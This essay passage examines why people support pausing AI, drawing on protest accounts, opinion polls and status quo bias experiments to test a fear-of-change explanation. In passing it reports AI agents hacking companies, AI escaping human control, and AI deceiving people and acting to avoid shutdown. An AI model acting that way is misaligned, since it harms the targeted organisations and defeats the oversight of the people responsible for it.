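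Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that today's models could cause a catastrophe but was alarmed by how quickly they were improving. He worried most about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothetical AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. "I'm not a luddite, but I wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity," he told Transformer.

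Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI's global organisation, argued in his speech that when so many people with different concerns all conclude that AI should slow down, it may be time to listen. Hanson might take the same variety of concerns as a sign that the conclusion came before the reasons. The march is not good evidence for either view. An artist whose work has been copied and an engineer who expects extinction are worried about different things, so neither makes the other's worry more likely to be true. And most of the people Transformer spoke to seem to have come with one main grievance each, as people in an ordinary coalition would.

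In San Francisco, a group called Stop the AI Race has one request, that the head of every major lab publicly promise to pause if all the others credibly do the same. Campbell (2026) reported in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* that dozens of people gathered outside Anthropic on 21 March and then went to OpenAI and xAI. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher who was one of the organisers, told reporters that an AI able to automate AI research and improve itself could cause human extinction. Futurism quotes him as adding that the lab heads say the risk is real.

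The same group drew a crowd in the low hundreds on 11 July. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, says he would have stayed at home if the organisers had built the march around the vague idea that AI is bad. He went because he liked that it made a demand the companies could meet. He isn't sure that the danger is existential, but he argues that nobody really understands how this powerful technology works, and that its profound effects on the economy and on people's minds are very hard to plan for. He also seems to anticipate something like Hanson's charge, since he insists that his response "isn't reflexive" and says he has been grappling with the technology for ten years.

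Sloan mostly objects to the pace. So does the Extinction Rebellion volunteer, who heard marchers describe a loss of control, with AI systems turning up in workplaces and schools before anyone had asked whether people wanted them. She calls this "harder to name but deeply felt". These complaints are the closest the marchers' own words come to fear of change, but they differ from an objection to the future itself, because someone who minds only the speed should be content to reach the same future more slowly. Sloan wants caution measured in years instead of weeks, and he isn't asking anyone to give up the language models they already have. It is less clear whether he would ever agree that society had caught up.

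### What the marchers made of one another

A London marcher who posted *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* was put off by the talk of extinction. The marcher sees "AI" as a marketing term for a jumble of technologies, many of them put to bad uses, and as a way of keeping old forms of power in place. In this view, a speaker who warns that AI might end the world is advertising for AI companies.

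Another marcher had the opposite complaint. This one expected superintelligence to kill everyone but was otherwise hopeful about AI, thought most of the speeches were generic attacks on big technology companies, and stayed silent during several of the chants. This marcher also favoured designer babies, which someone at the march was handing out leaflets against. A count of the crowd would include both marchers despite their differing views.

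Some people who work on extinction risk would rather not have such allies. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, predicts that passionate people who understand the problem poorly would overwhelm any alliance. He gives the water use of data centres as an example of what the two sides can't agree on. PauseAI's separate American organisation, however, welcomes anyone who agrees with its proposals, whatever their reasons.

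The director of PauseAI UK writes in *One year of PauseAI UK* that the threat of automation or killer robots will motivate many people more than extinction does, and that these concerns are "a good stepping stone" towards worrying about extinction. If he is right, some members will join because they worry about their jobs and talk about extinction a year later. An outsider may think they took a position first and looked for reasons afterwards, but they may just have learned something from the people they met.

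Distrust of companies can be a motive on its own. Stop AI, a San Francisco group that has blocked the doors of OpenAI, wants a permanent ban on human-level AI and anything beyond it. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of its leaders, met the founders at a protest in support of Palestine. She told Morgan (2026) that the problem with AI is that corporations run the world and don't care what happens to people, and that for her the campaign is "really about being anti-establishment, being anti-fascist". Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder who has since left, had earlier gone on hunger strike over climate change and protested about abortion rights by spending 28 hours on top of a bridge.

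Kaufmyn's explanation supports neither side of the argument about fear. She would presumably distrust the corporations even if their AI were harmless, so her support is little evidence of how dangerous it is. But she wants to break the power of corporations, which would be an enormous change, so it would be strange to attribute her support to a fear of change.

In September 2026, tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI UK's campaign within days, after news reports that AI agents had hacked companies and warnings of a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports the group's director as saying that people had suddenly understood the message. They seem to have been reacting to news of a danger, though the news also made the danger easier to picture, as ChatGPT had in 2022.

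By the end of the year, the London partners were holding separate events. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports around 1,000 people at a PauseAI rally on 21 November and hundreds at a march by Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion on 5 December. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* gives misinformation, surveillance, copyright, the environment and a lack of democratic control as reasons to join the December march. It asks for regulation and doesn't mention extinction or a pause, so a person could have marched that day without supporting a pause. In the United States, the coalition has stayed more united. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, an October protest, lists Stop the AI Race as a partner alongside a nurses' union, the Women's March and several climate groups.

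Nobody knows how many people marched for each reason, because no researcher seems to have systematically surveyed the marchers or the groups' members. The accounts above are from marchers whom a journalist happened to stop, or who wrote about the day themselves. The lack of research on AI protest groups was already a difficulty for *Go Mobilize*, a study of what they could learn from campaigns against genetically modified crops. PauseAI UK's director believes that a large fraction of his members are new to activism and that they are relatively moderate, but this is only his impression. A one-page questionnaire given to every tenth marcher would provide much better evidence.

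### Family, faith and work

Some supporters' reasons have more to do with their own lives than with AI. At the San Francisco march in March, a statistics professor from Berkeley came from his son's birthday party and spoke about telling the boy, years from now, that adults had protested so that he would get the chance to grow up. Laiba Rehman, whom the magazine Huck interviewed for *The people fighting back against an AI future*, had been studying astrophysics and teaching herself biology because she wanted to cure death. She now thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years and has put her degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI. She says she cries about it a few times a week because "I love everyone and I don't want the world to end".

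The professor's love for his son explains why he would act on a risk once he believed in it, but it doesn't explain how he came to believe in it or settle whether he is right.

Religious reasons are less prominent in what individual marchers say, though faith groups helped write the Pro-Human declaration. At a Stop AI vigil outside San Francisco's City Hall in late 2025, one member invited the others to pray for the protection of every human life, including the lives of people who work at AI companies, and called these lives sacred. Someone who believes that has a strong reason to oppose anything likely to kill people, but would still need other grounds for thinking that AI is likely to do so.

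People who talk about their work tend to be more concrete. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer, who describes herself as a mother and a creative worker, met teachers, artists, programmers and writers who wondered what would happen to their livelihoods if automation came faster than society could adapt. A lawyer who had stopped to watch told her that AI sometimes drafts documents better than he does, and that he was worried about his job. Lindsay Nikole, one of the video creators who signed Team Human's statement, fears for creativity, critical thinking and the environment. An artist who expects to lose commissions has reason to support a pause even if AI threatens nobody's life. Her support is therefore poor evidence about whether AI could cause extinction, but she fears a specific loss, not simply the unfamiliar.

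The AI company employees who signed July's letter have the opposite interest, as their salaries depend on the technology. In the text Mowshowitz reprinted, they begin by writing that AI "could help create a dramatically better future". They then warn that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. Like Pachocki, they want a way to slow a change they are helping to bring about.

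### What people's own accounts can establish

During the London march, a passer-by asked the Extinction Rebellion volunteer what her biggest fears about AI were. Warfare and surveillance came to mind first, but she thought these were hard to explain to a stranger in the middle of a march, so she told him about the energy and water that data centres use. Her answer was honest, since she does worry about nature, but a researcher would have recorded the environment as her main concern.

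Organisers choose their reasons in much the same way. Stop AI's new leader moved the group away from talking only about extinction because he thinks people shut down when they get too frightened. Burns-Curd may have been doing something similar when he said he wasn't a Luddite, since people tend to say that when they expect to be called one.

People can also be wrong about their own motives even when they aren't tailoring their answers to an audience. Suppose a man who grew up in a family that was always short of money turns down a job at a promising new company, explaining that most new companies fail. He believes this, and it may well be true. Yet a friend with the same information and a more comfortable childhood might have taken the job. The man might sincerely deny that his childhood had anything to do with his decision.

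Interviews and speeches can therefore show which reasons people endorse, but not what caused them to want a pause. Endorsed reasons still matter because people are prepared to defend them and opponents can answer them. For example, if Barto is worried because nobody understands the models, good evidence that researchers had come to understand them should reassure him. If it didn't, that would suggest he had another reason for worrying. His statements can't rule out that he is also influenced by a fear of change he hasn't noticed. But a motive that almost nobody reports needs its own evidence, and the fact that people don't always know their motives isn't evidence for any particular one.

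The prediction that supporters of a pause are wary of new technology in general is better tested by how they have spent their lives than by their assurances. Barto helped to found a branch of AI, Perilli spent years promoting automation, and Rehman wanted to abolish death, which would change human life about as much as anything could. The prediction looks wrong for them. But they may not be typical, since FLI had sought out technologists for its letter and Huck may have picked Rehman because her story was surprising.

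The evidence about ordinary marchers is mixed. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer says the placards "weren't anti-technology" and that many in the crowd could imagine AI tools that help people be creative. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it is better to engage with these groups than dismiss them as technophobes. But he also said that for many people AI is the sum of all their fears about technology. Several of the London marchers doubted that most people would benefit from AI tools at all, and someone had brought the leaflets about designer babies. One musician suggested allowing only licensed uses of AI.

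Struckman and Kupiec used questionnaires to ask signers what excited them about AI and what made them nervous, but did not ask about any other technology. Anyone who asks marchers about other technologies will need to word the question carefully, because a person who dislikes AI, social media and gene editing may be wary of anything new or may, like Kaufmyn, distrust the corporations that sell these technologies. Asking about the same new treatment twice, once as a company's product and once as the work of a public hospital, would help distinguish these motives.

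## What surveys show about public support

Most polls of the American general public since 2023 have found a majority in favour of a pause, but support depends heavily on the question. In one survey, 63% of voters chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Such swings test Hanson's explanation better than the totals do, because the answers of people who simply dread change should vary little with the alternative offered.

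### Support from 2023 to 2026

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that about 60% of people polled in 2023 supported FLI's six-month pause. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyses a more detailed survey from that summer, in which American adults rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 4.90 for "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and 4.66 for a ban on AI smarter than humans. The midpoint is 4, so people leaned slightly towards both policies.

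Britons were less keen on a much broader ban, on new AI research. It was the only policy that more people opposed than supported in ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), a survey by a think tank with corporate funders. Yet only 21% thought creating superintelligence was a good idea. Someone could hold both views if they wanted research to continue but stop short of superintelligence, which is roughly what FLI's 2025 statement proposes.

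Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that two-thirds of Americans surveyed favoured pausing AI that could beat humans at most tasks until there were stronger regulations. More than half of these supporters were strongly in favour. The firm told respondents that "some experts have proposed a temporary pause", and the mention of experts may have encouraged some people to agree.

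The Future of Life Institute (FLI) commissioned its own poll from Bryson Gillette a few weeks before it published the superintelligence statement. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" that mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks, and said AI might go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought companies should not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never develop it. The same share supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 30% of adults chose "never" for superhuman AI.

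The AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, surveyed likely voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The survey included the question with the 63% and 21% results. On another question, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

The 68% figure that Team Human cites comes from a September 2026 poll of likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill, conducted by the progressive polling firm Data for Progress. Respondents had to judge the bill's ban on superintelligence and its pause on advanced AI together, so those who liked only the pause couldn't say so. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the result without giving the exact question or naming a sponsor.

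| Date | Pollster and sponsor | Sample | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2023 | Academic survey, analysed by Bullock and colleagues | 1,099 US adults | Ban on AI smarter than humans | Average of 4.66 out of 7 | |
| July–August 2025 | Verasight, no sponsor named | 1,509 US adults | Temporary pause until regulations are stronger | 67% | 16% |
| September–October 2025 | Bryson Gillette, for FLI (campaign) | 2,000 US adults | No superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever | 64% | 16% |
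| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute (advocacy group) | 1,007 likely US voters | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute (advocacy group) | The same voters | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute (advocacy group) | The same voters | No AI smarter than humans until companies can control it | 82% | 8% |
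| September 2026 | Data for Progress, no sponsor named | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Sanders–Casar bill | 68% | 25% |

Groups with a stake in the results paid for several of these polls. FLI wanted a prohibition on superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute's report argues for binding standards, which got more support than every alternative in its survey. Verasight's 67% is close to FLI's 64%, so FLI's majority probably isn't just a result of the questions it chose.

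Pollsters without a stake have more often asked about the pace of AI than about a pause. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February. In October, 64% told AP-NORC, a polling centre run with the Associated Press, that AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). But people who think AI is moving too fast may not want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not to stop it.

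Support for a pause appears to have risen only a little since 2023, from about 60% to 68%, although in 2026 AI agents hacked companies and researchers at the leading labs warned publicly of extinction. Hanson could say he would expect this if support doesn't depend on danger. But the pollsters asked about different policies in different words, which alone can move a result by much more than eight points. The two questions about pace aren't comparable either. In Pew's survey 16% were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%. If we leave out those who were unsure, Pew's 63% becomes 75%, so we can't conclude that opinion didn't change between February and October.

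When Gallup and Bentley University repeated a survey question about AI, the share of Americans who believe it does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026, Semafor reported. The question was about AI in general, though, and a person can think AI is harmful without wanting a pause.

### What happens when the alternative or the cost changes

The ban in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) survey was effectively a pause. It would make building AI more powerful than today's illegal "for the time being", until research had proved that such systems would be safe. The mandatory standards would instead require companies to build in guardrails against extreme risks, including people using AI to make bioweapons and AI escaping human control.

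The same voters answered both questions. Of every 100, 63 chose the ban over no regulation and 21 chose it over safety standards. So at least 42 of the 63 who first chose the ban, or two-thirds, dropped it when the alternative was safety standards.

This is hard to explain if most of them feared change itself. Companies could still build AI that transformed work and science under mandatory standards, so people who objected to how strange that future would be would have had little reason to switch, while those who objected to particular dangers would have had a good reason, because the standards are meant to address them. The institute concludes that support for the ban "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative".

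Still, some voters may have switched because standards sounded like the moderate choice, and people often avoid options that seem extreme. Others may have expected standards to slow AI down a good deal. The wording also makes it easy to assume that the guardrails would work, which people who want a pause tend to doubt. Voters told that nobody yet knows how to build such guardrails might have gone back to the ban.

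Opinion shifted less in a pair of questions about local data centres. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, 57% wanted to ban it, compared with 38% when the alternative included guardrails and job protections. The shift may have been smaller because people also object to data centres' use of water and power, which AI safety rules don't address.

Other pollsters have mentioned a cost of going slowly:

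- Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.
- In The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, against 23% who favoured moving fast.
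- Two-thirds of respondents to a British survey wanted close regulation of AI companies "even if that slows development", according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*.
- Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans*, from a group campaigning for AI regulation, gives a lower figure of 57% for more government oversight at the price of slower progress.

Most respondents therefore still favor caution when a question mentions a downside. But careful development and closer regulation are both much milder than a pause, and "slower progress" is a vague downside. It is also difficult to say how many people it put off. In the Demand Progress poll, 79% wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them. Support was 57% on the question that mentioned slower progress, but that question was about a different policy, so the drop may not be due to the mention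 of slower progress. Measuring that effect would require splitting the sample at random and mentioning the downside to only one half, and none of these results comes from such an experiment.

Two questions in the AI Policy Institute's survey come closest to testing the argument about China. In the first, 65% of respondents supported a formal safety review for advanced AI when warned that it might slow innovation. In the second, 55% supported shared safety standards with other countries when warned that China might carry on without restrictions. Among Republicans, the figures were 66% and 49%. The argument about China may account for some of the difference, but opponents in the second question also warned that foreign governments could gain influence over American companies. In AP-NORC's survey, slightly under half of respondents thought it highly important for the government to compete with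 China on AI, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control.

In FLI's poll, 83% of respondents thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, meaning AI that performs as well as skilled human experts across many tasks. Yet 57% wanted developers to wait until it was proven safe, or never to build it, so at least 40% of respondents gave both answers. They may have weighed the cures against the danger and decided that the cures could wait, or the cures may not have affected their view on waiting. Only an experiment that varied the number of cures at stake could distinguish between these explanations.

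FLI's poll suggests that proof of safety would matter to many people who want to hold back AI. It found that 57% of respondents would hold back expert-level AI. This included 40% who would let development go ahead once it was proven safe and controllable, and 17% who said never. For superhuman AI the split was much closer, at about 34% to 30%. The people who said never are the most likely to oppose AI whatever its consequences, but some may believe that nobody could prove such a system safe.

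### Which concerns rank highest

Job losses rank at or near the top of most lists of concerns about AI. Nearly eight in ten Americans in the Gallup and Bentley survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten did, and in King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), six in ten Britons expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He pictured an unfamiliar future clearly, as Hanson would expect, but he saw the loss of his own job in it.

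When pollsters ask about loss of control, it ranks about as high as jobs. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

Many Americans also distrust businesses and the government on AI. Only 27% told Gallup that they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* (2026) describes a Pew survey in which 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government to regulate it.

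In a YouGov poll from March 2025, which FLI quotes, 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race, half as many as the 74% who were concerned about technology companies gaining too much power. Yet in FLI's own poll, extinction tied for first place among the reasons not to develop superhuman AI, at 66%. The two polls measure different things, since a person can think extinction very unlikely and still agree that it would be an excellent reason not to build superhuman AI.

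The reasons in FLI's list hardly differ in popularity. For superhuman AI, they range from 66% (extinction and AI that becomes impossible to control) to 61% ("transformation of human society and values"). This last reason is the closest any of these polls comes to measuring fear of change, because it names no particular harm. A clear majority accepted it, which gives Hanson some support, though it was the least popular reason on the list.

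Answers about AI's benefits in the same poll also hint at unease about change. Curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI for 83% of respondents, but only 58% thought "ending disease, aging, and death" was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. A general preference for expert-level AI may explain some of this gap but not all of it, because competing with other countries was about equally popular as a reason for both kinds of AI, at 60% and 59%. Some people seem to want medicine to cure the sick but not to end old age. They might dislike so large a change, or worry about something more specific, such as overcrowding.

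*Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (King's College London, 2026) reports a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 British adults, conducted in June 2026, in which 42% said they deliberately limit how much AI they use. The most common reason was concern about privacy and data security (29%). The second was preferring to keep working the way they do now (22%), which sounds much more like attachment to the status quo. But people can prefer a familiar routine because it works well, and someone who would rather write their own emails doesn't necessarily want governments to stop the training of new models.

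In the same survey, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. In *Down with AI doom*, Devlin (2026), the professor who led the survey, writes that a feeling of powerlessness is feeding resentment of the big technology companies. Some of the London marchers similarly said that AI had turned up at work and at school without anyone asking them. This is an objection to having no choice, and it would apply to a harmless technology too. Someone who feels this way might be content with the same change if it were optional.

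### Which concerns go with support for a pause

The most common worry about AI may not be the reason people want a pause. Nearly everyone might worry about jobs, for example, including people who oppose a pause. To find out what distinguishes supporters from opponents, researchers compare people who differ in one respect but are otherwise alike.

Bullock and colleagues used the 2023 survey to examine how perceived risk relates to support for slowing or banning AI. They measured perceived risk by averaging how far people agreed that AI was likely to cause extinction, and that it might harm them personally, other Americans and future generations. Perceived risk was by far the strongest remaining predictor of support when they compared people with the same age, sex, income, education, race and politics, similar exposure to AI, and the same trust in AI, AI companies and the government. People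 who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk (about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale) scored on average 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI (roughly three-quarters of a point) and 0.59 higher on support for bans (roughly one point).

Trust mattered less once the analysis included perceived risk. People who trusted AI systems were somewhat less likely to support either policy, with coefficients of −0.18 for slowing AI and −0.16 for bans. People who trusted AI companies were also less likely to support slowing AI (−0.14), but trust in companies had no clear relationship with support for bans. People who thought the government could regulate AI were slightly more likely to support both. In this sample, distrust of companies added little to what perceived risk already predicted, though Kaufmyn's distrust of corporations may be a powerful motive for her.

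Support is therefore higher among people who see more danger in AI, which seems to contradict the prediction that perceived danger should hardly affect it. But the survey measured both at the same time, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Someone who already disliked the idea of a world full of AI might agree both that AI is harmful and that the government should slow it. Bullock and colleagues call for experiments to separate cause from effect.

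The survey also doesn't show which worry best predicts support for a pause. Its measure of risk combines extinction with more ordinary harm and doesn't mention jobs or misinformation, so it can't show whether people who expect to lose their jobs are more likely to want a pause than people who expect extinction. The other polls here rank people's worries but don't report which of them predicts support for a pause when the rest are held constant.

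### Agreement bias and low knowledge

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, especially on a subject they have never considered. Pollsters call this agreement bias, and it may have inflated the 82% who agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it. The statement mentioned no competing policy or downside, and it is awkward to disagree that people should control what they build.

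The 2023 survey allows a rough estimate of agreement bias, because it also included the opposite statement, "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development". A consistent person who gives the statement in favour a 6 should give its opposite a 2, so the two averages should add up to 8. The averages were 4.90 for the statement in favour and 3.40 for its opposite, which add up to 8.30. If agreement bias raised both by the same amount, it added about 0.15 to each, and the true average in favour was about 4.75. That is still well above the midpoint of 4, so agreement bias can't explain most of the support in this survey.

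People don't agree with every proposed ban. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked American adults in 2024 about a government ban on AI that could have experiences such as pleasure and pain, and 31% agreed while 41% disagreed. Yet in the 2023 survey, a global ban on developing sentience in AI averaged 4.82 out of 7, higher than a ban on AI smarter than humans. The two surveys described a similar idea in different words, which is a good reason to be cautious with any single poll, as the Centre for the Governance of AI's *What does the public think about AI* advises.

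Low knowledge makes answers less reliable in another way. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a 16-question test about what AI can already do. Among the 15% with the lowest scores, between 48% and 52% accepted each reason against superhuman AI, including extinction (48%) and the transformation of society and values (50%). Among the highest scorers, 79% accepted extinction and 66% accepted transformation. Perhaps people who know little about AI have a general feeling about it, good or bad, and apply it to whatever the pollster mentions.

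The low scorers' views on policy were also hard to reconcile. An immediate pause was their second most popular approach, yet 39% of them supported "unrestricted development", an unusually high share. When they had to choose one position, only 23% wanted companies to develop superhuman AI in the normal way or as fast as possible. People who work in AI may be just as prone to agree with opposite proposals. Slightly more than half of them supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both.

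In this poll, people who knew more about AI were more worried, whereas Hanson thinks that people imagine more dangers when they know less. Among the highest scorers on the knowledge test, 72% wanted superhuman AI held back permanently or until it was proven safe, compared with 49% of the lowest. However, respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and take action to avoid being shut down. Someone who believes those things will naturally be more worried, so the test may partly measure worry.

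People's ratings of their own knowledge suggest the opposite. More than half of those who would hold back superhuman AI said they had only a basic understanding of AI or none, whereas 36% of those content with its development described their knowledge as advanced or expert. Self-ratings aren't much better than the test, since confident people tend to rate themselves highly, and many of these self-described experts work in technology and have a stake in its growth. Neither measure is good enough to settle whether Hanson is right about ignorance and fear.

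### Who supports a pause

Older people are more cautious about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. But in the Axios Harris poll that found 77% of Americans in favour of slower development, Generation Z, the youngest adults, were more supportive (74%) than millennials (63%), though less so than baby boomers (91%), according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had become more negative most of all among young adults, and in Quinnipiac's poll Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs.

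Fear of the unfamiliar is a poor explanation for Generation Z's views of AI, though it might explain baby boomers' views. In the King's survey on pushback, Generation Z respondents used AI more regularly than millennials or boomers, but were also more likely to limit their use and to think AI had more risks than benefits. Jack Stilgoe, one of the researchers, says these findings contradict what companies often assume, that the people most familiar with a new technology will like it most. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) also found negative views of AI even among younger adults in the United States, while more Americans were using chatbots.

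Women are more cautious about AI than men. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of women were more concerned than excited, against 47% of men. In FLI's poll, men made up two-thirds of those content with the development of superhuman AI. After controlling for perceived risk and trust, Bullock and colleagues found only a small difference between the sexes in support for slowing or banning AI.

Support for a bill from Bernie Sanders varied less by party than one might expect, with 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans in favor. The gap was wider when the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between a temporary ban and no regulation, with 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans choosing the ban. When they could choose mandatory standards instead, only 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose the ban. In 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely to support bans.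 President Trump's opposition to a slowdown may partly explain the change, though these surveys also asked different questions.

Frequent users of AI tend to be less cautious about it. In FLI's poll, 30% of the people who would hold back expert-level AI had never used AI tools, while 40% of those content with its development used them daily. Bullock and colleagues also found that people with more exposure to AI were less likely to want it slowed, but the difference disappeared when they compared people with the same level of trust in AI. Using AI may lead people to trust it, or people who already trust it may use it more.

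None of these surveys reports whether supporters of a pause are also wary of gene editing, driverless cars or other new technology, although that would be one of the best tests of Hanson's explanation. The public as a whole does not seem hostile to technology. The CBS poll found optimism about scientific advances from AI, and about half of AP-NORC's respondents thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation. In the King's survey, 51% felt positive about wind turbines and only 29% about AI. But supporters of a pause may differ from the public as a whole. King's asked the same 2,055 adults about both technologies, so its researchers could check whether those who dislike AI also tend to dislike wind turbines, though a newer technology would make a better comparison.

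## Status quo bias and how to test for it

Status quo bias, which psychologists have studied in experiments, is closely related to fear of change. It means preferring an option more than its merits justify because it is the existing state. Someone with this bias might want a pause mainly because it would keep the world as it is.

### How the bias differs from caution

*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) reported the first experiments on the bias. It defines the status quo as doing nothing or sticking with a current or previous decision. Economists usually describe a rational chooser as ranking options by their features, so which option is already in place should not affect the choice.

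They tested this on 486 students in Boston University and Harvard classes. In one question, students imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some read that they had inherited a sum of money. Others read that much of it was already in one of the four investments, and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Students were more likely to choose an investment when much of the money was already in it.

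Samuelson and Zeckhauser extrapolated from their results that a candidate who would get half the vote in a race between two newcomers would win by 59% to 41% as the incumbent. The bias was stronger when there were more options and weaker when a student clearly preferred one of them. So if it affects opinion on AI, it probably has a stronger effect on poll respondents who have hardly thought about the subject than on people who have studied it for years. Afterwards, most of the students accepted that the group had shown the bias but doubted that they had shown it themselves.

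The finding has held up fairly well. *Revisiting status quo bias* reports two experiments, with just over 300 Americans each, that repeated four of the original questions. The bias appeared in three of them, including the inheritance question, but not in the one about the colour of a car.

Status quo bias also appears outside the laboratory. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Among those with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable one that the other group had. Among those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it and only 5.8% chose to pay more for the reliable one. Unless the two groups happened to have very different preferences about reliability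 and price, many of these customers chose the service they had because they were used to it.

Bostrom and Ord call a preference for the existing state a bias only when it is a mistake. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small West German town that had to move to make way for a mine. Planners offered dozens of layouts for the new site, and the townspeople chose one much like the old town, which had grown up over centuries without a plan. People who love their crooked streets can want them back without making an error, even if the layout looks inefficient. They would be mistaken if they believed that the old layout was better for traffic just because it was the old one.

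Two biases related to status quo bias can also influence people in other directions. Loss aversion means giving an outcome more weight when it looks like a loss than when it looks like a missed gain. It is probably one cause of status quo bias, because most changes bring both gains and losses. In the AI debate, it would tend to favour a pause. A translator who loses her job to AI has plainly lost something, whereas a patient who dies because a pause delayed a cure seems only to have missed a benefit.

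Omission bias is the tendency to prefer a harm caused by inaction to a smaller harm caused by action. Its effect depends on who is choosing. For a government, imposing a pause is an act and leaving the companies alone is an omission, so the bias would favour letting development continue. For an engineer deciding whether to train the next model, it would favour not training it.

Reasonable caution can lead to the same choice as any of these, but it responds to evidence. A man who uses his old ladder because he knows it holds his weight, and avoids a new one because nobody has tried it, isn't biased. He might be if he saw someone heavier climb the new one repeatedly and still refused to use it. Matthew Fisher, a psychologist who studies attitudes to technology, similarly says in Nautilus' *Why Are People Biased Against New Technology?* (2022) that favouring older things lets a "filter of time"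 sort out what is worth keeping, but that people can overdo it.

### Technologies older and younger than ourselves

Fisher and his colleague Adam Smiley ran the experiment that comes closest to testing Hanson's explanation (Smiley and Fisher 2022, *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*). They chose aerogel, an extremely light, porous material, because people knew so little about it that they would believe almost any date for its invention. They told some participants that aerogel was invented 15 years before they were born, and others that it was invented 15 years after. Everyone read the same description and then rated aerogel's impact on society from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive). Those who believed it was older than they were rated it higher on average, by a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25), or about a quarter of a point on this scale.

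The aerogel experiment was the first of four studies, which included 2,454 adults in total. In the other three, Smiley and Fisher found the same pattern for a wide range of well-known technologies. How old people were when a technology appeared strongly predicted what they thought of it. One study covered ten technologies, including drones, blockchain and self-driving cars, according to *The September Collection*, a podcast from the Association for Psychological Science. People who generally preferred the status quo were also more afraid of new technology.

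The results for real technologies are harder to interpret than those for aerogel, because researchers can't randomly assign how old people are when a technology arrives. Fisher concedes that older people may be in a better position to criticise smartphones, but he relies on the pattern recurring across more than 60 technologies.

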